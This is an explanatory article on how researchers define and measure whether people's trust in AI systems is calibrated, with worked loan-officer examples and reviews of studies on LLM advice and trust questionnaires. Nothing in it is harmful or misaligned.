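# Measuring whether people's trust in AI is calibrated when the right level differs from person to person

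## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to be calibrated?

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when a person trusts the system about as much as it deserves. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s for people who supervised process plants, aircraft and other automation. Researchers now apply it to software that recommends a diagnosis, a route or a lending decision. A person who trusts such software too much tends to accept its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little tends to reject good advice. To check calibration, a researcher has to measure the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, then compare them. Most of the difficulty is in the comparison, because people use the same rating scale differently and two people can both be right to trust the same system to different degrees.

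### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a bank gives a loan officer, Dana, an AI system that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. The recommendation is right for 80 of every 100 applications. That accuracy is part of the system's trustworthiness, meaning the properties that make trust in it deserved. Dana expects about 80 in 100 recommendations to be right, and this expectation is part of her trust. Her reliance is what she does with the recommendations. She accepts 97 of every 100, because she has only four minutes per application and more are waiting. Her trust is about right, and time pressure explains why she accepts more recommendations than she expects to be right, but someone who saw only the 97 acceptances might conclude that she trusts the system too much.

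Most researchers on AI use the definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review of research on automation, *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had variously defined it as a belief, an attitude, a willingness to act or the act itself. Lee and See put these in a sequence: beliefs about the system shape trust, which is an attitude; trust shapes the intention to rely on the system; and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

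(Some writers draw the line elsewhere. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, point out that people rely on inanimate objects and feel no betrayal when these fail, whereas trust involves treating the other party as having intentions. On that usage "reliance" names a cooler attitude. Here it names behaviour throughout.)

One easily missed part of the definition is vulnerability. If nothing bad can happen to Dana when the system errs, she has nothing to trust it with. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) concludes that experiments which only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

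The other is the phrase about an individual's goals. Jacovi and colleagues also use credit scoring as an example, in which the loan officer risks a default while the applicant risks being refused a loan he deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. Suppose the system makes 20 errors per 100 applications, all of them wrongful refusals. Those errors don't matter to an officer who cares only about defaults, but they deny 20 applicants a loan. The accuracy is 80% for everyone, yet the system serves the officer's goals much better than the applicants'. So we can't fully describe how trustworthy a system is without specifying whose goals are at stake, which is one reason the right level of trust can differ between people.

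### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system. The arithmetic here treats a person's trust as the number of recommendations out of 100 that they expect to be right. Real trust has no such unit, and the questionnaires researchers usually use do not measure it this way.

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly and Dana expects 80%, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 95%, she over-trusts it by 15 percentage points, and if she expects 60%, she under-trusts it by 20. Lee and See call the second error "distrust", but "under-trust" is less confusing because Jacovi and colleagues use "distrust" for an active belief that a system will fail.

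Resolution measures how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the bank runs three versions of the system in turn, and three officers form a view of each version.

| Version | Right per 100 | Dana expects | Ben expects | Chloe expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60 | 74 | 70 | 60 |
| Second | 75 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| Third | 90 | 76 | 100 | 90 |

Dana looks perfectly calibrated on average, because her average expectation and the system's average accuracy across versions are both 75. But her trust varies by only 2 points while accuracy varies by 30, which is what Lee and See mean by poor resolution. Ben's trust rises by the full 30 points, but it is 10 points too high for every version. A study that tested only the second version would have found Dana calibrated and Ben too trusting, even though Ben's trust responds much more to changes in the system.

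Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. For example, the version that is right 80 times in 100 might be right on 54 of 60 applications from salaried applicants (90%) and 26 of 40 from self-employed applicants (65%). If Dana expects 80% for both groups, her trust matches the system's overall accuracy but is 10 points too low for salaried applicants and 15 points too high for self-employed ones. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. People's trust can be more specific than this. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

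Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time. If the system gets 80% of cases right for ten months of the year and 50% for the two months after a jump in interest rates, it averages 75% for the year. An officer who expects 75% all year matches the average but overestimates the system by 25 points in the two months when it is least accurate.

Trust that responds to change tends to respond late. Lee and See report a time-series analysis in which the effect of a fault on trust was largest immediately and then decayed exponentially. The fitted equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Suppose Dana's trust closes half of the gap between the accuracy she expects and the system's actual accuracy each week. If accuracy drops from 80 to 50, she expects 65 after one week and 57.5 after two. If the bank then repairs the system and accuracy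 returns to 80, she under-trusts it by 22.5 points. She has over-trusted and then under-trusted the system within two weeks, even though the way she forms her trust hasn't changed.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a nearly extreme case of specificity, in which a model is right only half the time but its errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals to the user. As an invented example, suppose the model gets 45 of 50 salaried applicants right and 5 of 50 self-employed ones. An officer who knows this can follow the model on the first group and ignore it on the second. She now has good reason to trust it on some cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues infer that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and has little to do with its general performance. Discrimination is the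 ability to make that separation case by case, and a person whose overall level of trust is perfectly calibrated can lack it entirely.

### From plant controllers to AI advice

In 1987, Bonnie Muir presented a model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the research back to her. *The More You Know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) restates her ideal as trust that exactly matches the system's actual abilities and performance.

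John Lee and Neville Moray then studied the question in the laboratory using a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could leave a controller on automatic or take over by hand. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports four of these experiments, which recorded operators' choices of control and their ratings of trust and of confidence in their own manual skill. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the controller, and automatic control when the reverse was true. Two people who trusted the same machine equally could therefore use it differently if they rated their own skill differently.

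In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglect of it, and found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. Lee and See linked the first two behaviours to attitudes, with over-trust leading to misuse and under-trust to disuse. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

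Sources differ on who coined the phrase "trust calibration". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, credit Lee and See, who themselves credit Muir and a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray. Another candidate is a 1994 conference paper by Bauhs and Cooke. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, it defined calibration as the relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability. Lee and Moray had used an attitude instead of reliance, which is a behaviour. Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The information therefore improved calibration when judged by attitude, but mostly not when judged by behaviour.

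When research turned to AI advice, the person's role changed too. An automatic pump controller acts on its own, and Lee and See observe that an operator who has switched it off can no longer watch it work. This may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a controller improves. A person using a decision aid sees the recommendation whether they follow it or reject it. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 publications on trust calibration and found such aids in every area of application they examined.

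### What a person may be trusting

This section has so far used accuracy as a proxy for trustworthiness. Lee and See, following Lee and Moray, list three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how accurate it has been. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Dana might trust the adviser because it was right last month, because she knows that it weighs income against debt, or because she has heard that the bank commissioned it to prevent bad loans.

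A newcomer to a system has no record to go on, so early trust often rests on the system's purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a written account of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. People also infer one basis for trust from another, such as a sound method from a good record. Trust based on purpose complicates calibration because researchers can compare trust with a lending model's accuracy, but they have no obvious percentage for how well its purpose agrees with Dana's. If she rates her trust low because she suspects that the bank tuned the system to increase lending volume, a researcher who compares her rating with the accuracy figure will record under-trust, perhaps wrongly.

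### The right level for the wrong reason

Defining calibration as a match leaves out where the trust came from, which is central to the account by Jacovi and colleagues. They describe a person as trusting a system to keep a particular "contract", such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. The system is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it, and the person's trust is *warranted* only if this trustworthiness causes it. Their criterion is whether hypothetically changing the system's capability would change the person's trust. If it would, the trust is warranted.

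The two definitions can give different results. Dana expects 80 in 100 recommendations to be right because the interface looks expensive, and 80 are right. By the matching definition, her trust is calibrated, with an error of zero. The bank's engineers then degrade the model so that only 55 in 100 are right, but they don't change the interface, and Dana still expects 80. Her trust was unwarranted all along, and its initial match with the model's accuracy was luck. Ben bases his trust on his own record of past files. He expected 70 when the accuracy was 80, and he expects 45 after the change. His trust is warranted because it fell by 25 points when the accuracy did, but it was 10 points too low both times.

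Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust, and that in this case the user's trust is not betrayed. But they also remark that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", and both Scharowski and colleagues and Wischnewski and colleagues conflate the two terms. It is better to use "calibrated" for the level of trust and "warranted" for its cause.

In Jacovi and colleagues' test of their criterion, researchers measure trust, change the model's real trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle), and measure trust again. This is stricter than looking at resolution across versions. Chloe's expectations of 60, 75 and 90 tracked the three versions perfectly, but if each version also had a more attractive screen than the last, she may have been responding to the screens. As Jacovi and colleagues note, a bigger budget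 tends to improve the model and the interface together, so only an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed can separate their effects. The test is also practical because it needs only a change in the same person's rating, so researchers don't have to decide what accuracy a rating of 5 out of 7 stands for. Without knowing that, however, they cannot tell whether the person's level of trust was right.

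The test can also miss warranted trust. Suppose Chloe trusts the system because the bank's validation team approves each version and would withdraw a bad one. Jacovi and colleagues allow for trust that comes through experts, and worse performance would lower Chloe's trust through the team's response. But an experimenter who secretly degraded the model in the morning and questioned her that afternoon, before the team had acted, would see no change and score her trust as unwarranted.

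### Deciding twice

Many experiments on advice use a set-up that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995 for advice between people. *The Effectiveness of Imperfect Weighting in Advice Taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes the steps. The "judge" makes an estimate alone, receives an estimate that the "advisor" made independently, and then keeps or revises the first estimate. In studies of AI, the advisor is the system. Dana reads a file and puts the risk of default at 10%, the system shows 30%, and she settles on 20%, moving halfway towards the advice.

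The first answer is needed because acceptance alone is ambiguous. If Dana approves a loan that the system also recommends, she may have followed the advice, or she may have made up her mind before she saw it. A bank that shows the recommendation as soon as the file opens never records what she would have decided alone, so it can't tell which happened. With both answers, a researcher can see whether the advice changed her decision and, once the right answer is known, whether the change was for the better. This measures her reliance on the system, but a separate measurement is needed to tell whether she relied on it because she trusted it or because she had a queue of files to get through.

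## Why calibrate trust instead of raising it or improving the AI?

Calibrating trust requires measuring both the AI system and the people who use it. A bank whose loan officers use an AI system poorly has simpler options, such as encouraging them to trust the system more, ordering them to check every recommendation, or buying a more accurate system. Each works in some circumstances, and some arithmetic shows which.

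### Raising trust

Dana's system gives the right recommendation on 80 of every 100 applications. Suppose she has time to think about each file, and accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Approval and refusal are the only options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the correct decision, and she makes 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. Ben can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts three-quarters of each, so he makes 60 + 5 = 65. If the bank persuades both officers to accept everything, they each make 80 correct decisions, which is 15 more for Ben and 4 fewer for Dana. If the system's accuracy later falls to 55% and they still accept everything, they each make 55.

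People are sometimes in Ben's position. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) looked at items where a worker's own answer disagreed with that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The workers sided with the model on 70% of these items. The paper then simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be correct, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule sided with the model about 92% of the time and raised the accuracy of the final answers from 85.1% to 87.7%. So calibrating these workers' trust would mostly have meant raising it. (GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so an employer who cared only about accuracy on this task would have done slightly better without the workers.)

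The paper recommends raising trust only in cases where the AI is strong. To follow that advice, the bank has to measure calibration, because it has to find out which cases those are and whether its officers already trust the system enough in them.

### Checking every output

Suppose the bank replaces the system with one that is right 98% of the time, so it makes 20 wrong recommendations per 1,000 applications. An uncaught error costs the bank $300 on average. A check takes an officer ten minutes and costs $10.

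| Policy | Cost of checking | Errors caught | Losses avoided | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check nothing | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check all 1,000 files, catch every error | $10,000 | 20 | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Check all 1,000 files, catch half the errors | $10,000 | 10 | $3,000 | −$7,000 |
| Check 100 files at random, catch every error in them | $1,000 | 2 | $600 | −$400 |
| Check the 100 files most likely to be wrong, catch 15 errors | $1,000 | 15 | $4,500 | +$3,500 |

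With these costs, checking every file saves money only if the error rate is above 10/300, or about 3.3%, even if officers catch every error. It would have saved a lot of money with the old system, which made 200 errors per 1,000 files. It would also save money at 98% accuracy if each error cost $30,000, so people with different stakes should check different amounts.

Officers are unlikely to catch every error when errors are this rare. At 98% accuracy, an officer checks 50 files for each error on average, which takes more than eight hours. In visual search tasks such as screening luggage by X-ray, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Something similar probably happens to an officer who has just confirmed forty recommendations in a row.

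Rare errors also make it hard to notice that a system has got worse. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% doubles the number of errors but adds only two per hundred files. According to the review *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones.

Only the last policy in the table makes money, and it requires officers who know where errors are likely. An officer who knows only that the system is 98% accurate does best to check nothing. Knowing the accuracy is still useful, but an error in her trust costs money only when it changes what she does. If she thought the accuracy was 90%, she would expect 100 errors costing $30,000, check everything, and cost the bank at least $4,000. But if she thought it was 97%, she would check nothing, as she would if she knew the true figure.

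### Waiting for a better system

A more accurate system can help even if people become careless with it. If officers caught 60% of the old system's 200 errors, 80 got through. With the new system, only 20 would get through even if nobody checked anything. But carelessness can outweigh the improvement when the first system is already good. If officers catch 60% of the 20 errors made at 98% accuracy, 8 get through. If the bank then moves to a 99% accurate system and officers stop checking, 10 get through.

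Accuracy on single answers also overstates how reliable an AI agent is on a long task, where it carries out many steps by itself. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it completes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%. Agents can repair some of their own mistakes, so these figures may be too low. But a user who judges the finished work by the accuracy of a typical step will over-trust it.

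It would help if a system declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models do this badly because their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The usual measure of this separation is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published values the paper collected for models answering factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

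In its example, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. Out of 100 questions, the user gets roughly 37 correct answers, 2 wrong ones, and no answer to the other 61. Most leading models rarely decline to answer, so their users have to find the errors among the correct answers.

Improving the AI also makes some kinds of miscalibration more harmful. In *AI-Assisted Classification*, calibrating trust helped more where the AI was strong, presumably because workers who kept their own answers were passing up better ones from the AI. If a bank buys a much better system but its officers' opinion of the AI doesn't change, the bank will waste part of what it paid.

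### How well people judge language models

Calibrating trust would matter little if people already judged AI systems accurately. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible outputs.

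The researchers measured calibration by the expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped the ratings by level of confidence, found the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of ratings in its group. For example, suppose a participant rates 30 answers at 90%, and 18 of them are right, and rates 10 answers at 50%, and 5 of them are right. The first gap is 30 points and the second is zero, so the error is (30 × 30 + 10 × 0) / 40 = 22.5 points.

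With the models' ordinary explanations, this error was much larger for the participants than for the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the participants' error came from overestimating the models' accuracy. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For GPT-3.5, their error was about 29 points, the same as everyone else's.

Discrimination was even worse. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 for all three, only slightly better than guessing. Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A company could therefore increase trust in its model by making the model's answers longer.

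The size of the overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected a more ordinary mix would have overestimated the models' accuracy here even if they knew roughly how accurate the models usually were. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which depends on how people ranked the answers.

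These models are now old, but newer work gives little reason to think that people learn to judge AI just by using it. Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied 418 people using an AI system that analysed images of skin lesions. Brief experience with the system did not steadily improve their calibration. Telling them about its limitations helped, but only on measures taken case by case. Participants also struggled to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy when they rated a case.

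Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, limited these errors to some of the cases. The physicians exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

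This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without advice. Suppose physicians score 75 on their own and 85 with correct advice. Physicians who ignored every flawed suggestion would still score 10 points lower on those cases than physicians given correct advice. Asking for a diagnosis before giving the advice would have shown whether the flawed advice misled physicians or just failed to help them.

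*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of a remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

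Since the treatment group got both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The case-specific rating seems more likely to have helped. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a physician who believed a high benchmark figure would have trusted them too much. The rating could flag the wrong ones if the three other models did not make the same mistakes.

### Whether better calibration improves decisions

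Researchers usually assume that people with calibrated trust make better decisions. Merritt, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (2015) with 155 students who screened X-ray images using an automated aid. They measured calibration in three ways. Perceptual accuracy was how close a student's estimate of the aid's reliability was to its actual reliability at one point in time. Perceptual sensitivity was how well the estimate followed changes in reliability, and trust sensitivity was how well the student's trust followed those changes.

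Only perceptual accuracy, which concerns a belief about the aid's reliability, predicted how well the students performed and how often they caught the aid's failures. The two measures of responsiveness, which is what Lee and See's idea of resolution describes, predicted neither. Together, the three measures accounted for 9% of the variance in performance and 4% of the variance in failure detection. The researchers observed calibration but did not manipulate it, so attentive students may have been better both at judging the aid and at screening.

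The relationship may be weak because most errors in trust leave behaviour unchanged, as with the loan officer who thinks a 98% accurate system is 97% accurate. It also doesn't show how much people would gain from correcting the errors that do affect their behaviour. The 2.6-point gain in *AI-Assisted Classification* is one estimate. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) produced others by applying a learning algorithm to data from recent experiments on AI advice. The algorithm learned from the outcomes when to follow the AI, and its choices earned higher rewards in every dataset. Both papers calculated what people could have gained by following a rule, but people might ignore such a rule or apply it badly. Evidence from ordinary work is also scarce, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 publications they surveyed.

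Experiments with real people give mixed results. Many show users how confident the AI is in each answer to help them decide how much to trust it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews work in which this helped people calibrate their trust but wasn't enough to improve joint decisions. It also describes an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the display overstated the AI's confidence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result. A false picture of the AI can evidently improve decisions, for instance when people would otherwise give its advice too little weight.

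More information can also hinder users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites an experiment in which users saw the steps a language model took to reach its decision. This encouraged them to think critically but also overloaded them, and the team performed no better. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which users who got more information about a model became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

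To choose well between their own answer and the AI's, people also need to judge their own accuracy correctly. Suppose Dana correctly believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, but thinks she is right 85% of the time when the true figure is 70%. She will overrule the AI too often. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibrating people's self-confidence improved the joint performance of the human and the AI.

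Even if a person and an AI system are both calibrated, combining their judgments can give worse results than using either alone. Suppose the system reports 70% confidence on each of 100 files and is right on 70 of them. Dana is 80% confident on 50 files, where she gets 40 right, and 60% confident on the other 50, where she gets 30 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both get 70 right. If Dana follows whichever of them is more confident, she trusts herself on the first 50 files and the system on the rest. But if the system was right on all of the first 50 and only 20 of the rest, she ends up with 40 + 20 = 60 right.

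*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* cites a general proof by Peng and colleagues that no fixed, non-trivial rule for combining calibrated predictions is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse predictor. The paper also reports that calibrating the AI's confidence separately within different groups of cases is a partial remedy. In the example, the system would report 100% on Dana's first 50 files and 40% on the rest. Following whichever of Dana and the system is more confident would then give 50 + 30 = 80 correct decisions.

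Finally, a person may recognise a wrong answer but have nothing better to replace it with. Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match. Calibration and discrimination improved, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they answered differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

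Each question had four options, which makes this result less surprising. If a participant knows that the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, but knows nothing else about the question, each of the other three options has a 20% chance. She should keep the model's answer even though it is probably wrong, and should switch only if its chance of being right falls below 25%. With two options, as in Dana's case, she should switch whenever it falls below 50%. The warning would also be useful to a participant who could look up the answer or ask an expert, but participants in this experiment had no one to ask.

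## What can questionnaires show about calibration?

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. These measure perceived trust, which suits the definition of trust as an attitude. If the bank gives Dana a questionnaire every month, it can learn whether her trust in the lending system has risen or fallen. But to learn whether her trust is calibrated, the bank also needs to know what score the system deserves, which the usual questionnaires don't provide.

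### The main scales

AI researchers use the Trust in Automation Scale more than any other trust questionnaire. In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues found 16 studies that used it. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the scale in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven of its twelve statements express trust ("the system is dependable") and five express distrust ("I am wary of the system"). People answer each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one line. Researchers who accept this view reverse the distrust answers, turning a 2 into a 6, and average all twelve.

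Researchers often reword the scale's items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". The term used affects how people rate a technology, so a reworded scale needs to be tested again, but it rarely is. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale and a short form of it on a range of AI applications.

Psychologists have also written new scales for AI, which divide trust in different ways. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* covers ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. In 2023, Choung and colleagues published a different questionnaire that is also called the Trust in AI Scale. Its eleven items separate trust in how well the AI functions from a more human-like trust in its benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models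 does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) tried splitting benevolence from integrity, but kept them together because they correlated at 0.97.

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a six-item scale with one part for trust based on thinking and one for trust based on feeling. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States and identified four parts: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, present a scale only for health advice. Two studies that both report "trust in AI" may therefore have measured rather different attitudes.

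Researchers usually validate a trust scale by showing that its items correlate with each other as the theory predicts and that its scores correlate with related measures. The six-item scale for language models does well on the first test. That is a good reason to prefer it to questions made up for one study, but it doesn't show whether a score of 4 is too high for a particular model.

Many studies instead ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?" Scharowski and colleagues advise against this for a complex attitude like trust, and results from questions that researchers write themselves are hard to compare across studies. But single questions are quick to answer. Asking all twelve of Jian and colleagues' items after each of fifteen cases would take 180 answers, and by the end many participants would probably be answering at random.

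Short trust ratings may reflect what people have just seen more than long questionnaires do. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, participants rated their trust on a slider for each of fifteen cases and filled in the 30-item TAIS before and after. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. The set they saw explained 6.4% of the variance in the slider ratings, but only 0.2% in the final TAIS scores. A long, validated scale that hardly responds to how well the system has just performed may be measuring a general attitude to AI.

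### Separate scores for trust and distrust

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether Jian and colleagues' twelve items measure one thing. Each of 1,485 people in the United States watched two videos, one of a chatbot answering simple factual questions and one of an automated vehicle driving in a city. The AI made no mistakes in one video and failed badly in the other, where the chatbot called the sky brown or the vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, which gave 2,970 sets of answers.

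The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed set of underlying quantities reproduces the correlations between items. They compared a model with one quantity (trust) to one with two (trust and distrust).

| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
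| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model failed on all three measures. The two-factor model fit much better but still missed the RMSEA cut-off by a wide margin. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found.

The correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust makes them look more like opposites than they were among people judging systems of the same quality. It pools answers about good and bad systems, and a bad system both lowers trust and raises distrust. System quality explained 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust. Removing its effect leaves a correlation of roughly −0.5.

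Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the items could also explain the two factors. Every trust item is worded positively and every distrust item negatively, so a difference between the two attitudes looks the same as a difference in how people answer positive and negative statements. They reply that the two scores relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust but −0.32 with trust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations for each kind of feeling should be the same size.

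I'm not sure this settles it, because some people tick higher numbers whatever the question. That habit raises every correlation, so it would make the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker, which is the pattern in both pairs. It would also weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust.

Separate scores for trust and distrust are still the safer choice, because a single average can hide differences between users. Suppose a newcomer to chatbots has little reason to trust or distrust one, and averages 2 on the seven trust items and 2 on the five distrust items. With the distrust items reversed, her overall score is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 3.67. An experienced user who trusts the chatbot to write poems but not to find scientific references averages 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. His overall score is also 3.67, from (7 × 5 + 5 × 1.8) / 12. The newcomer needs experience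 with the system, but the experienced user may already be using it sensibly.

Scoring trust and distrust separately makes calibration harder to judge, because a researcher has to decide how much of each the system deserves.

### What a 5 out of 7 stands for

Calibrated trust is usually defined as a match between trust and trustworthiness, and *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) also uses this definition. It assumes that levels of the two can be compared. Both are latent, meaning they can't be observed directly. Researchers infer trust from questionnaire answers, scored in points, and capability from a sample of the system's work, scored as, say, the percentage of correct answers, and no rule converts one score into the other.

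Participants in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment gave a flawless chatbot an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7 after watching only a short video of it answering easy questions. The questionnaire doesn't show whether they should have trusted it more. If 1 stands for 0% and 7 for 100%, their average is about 60%, which would mean they under-trusted a perfect chatbot by 40 percentage points, but a cautious person might reasonably give that score after seeing so little.

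The conversion from questionnaire scores to percentages is also arbitrary. Ventura and colleagues rescaled TAIS scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the model's performance. The average answer at the end was 3.89 out of 5. Treating 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% turns this into 72%, while dividing by 5 gives 78%. If the system were right 75% of the time, the same answers would count as slight under-trust by the first method and slight over-trust by the second.

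Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six indicators of performance, including accuracy and recall (the share of melanomas that the model caught). TAIS scores came closest to recall, and the slider ratings came closest to the accuracy participants had experienced. They suspect that these matches were due to chance. With six indicators, a rating is likely to fall near one of them.

Subtracting performance from trust can also create a pattern that doesn't reflect what participants noticed. Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases participants saw explained much more of the variation in this gap than in trust, and they infer that participants noticed how well the system was doing. But suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 75 without noticing the system's performance. If the system is right on 60% of the cases in one set and 80% in another, the gaps are +15 and −5, and the set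 of cases explains all the variation in the gap.

### Comparing systems and correlating ratings

Researchers can avoid the conversion by checking only whether trust moves in the right direction. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method is to compare average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one. Scharowski and colleagues' participants would easily pass this test, since they rated the good chatbot 4.57 and the bad one 2.00.

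People can trust the more accurate of two systems more and still over-trust both. Suppose one system is right 60% of the time and users expect 85%, while another is right 90% of the time and users expect 95%. They overestimate the less accurate system by 25 points, and over-trust does the most damage with that system.

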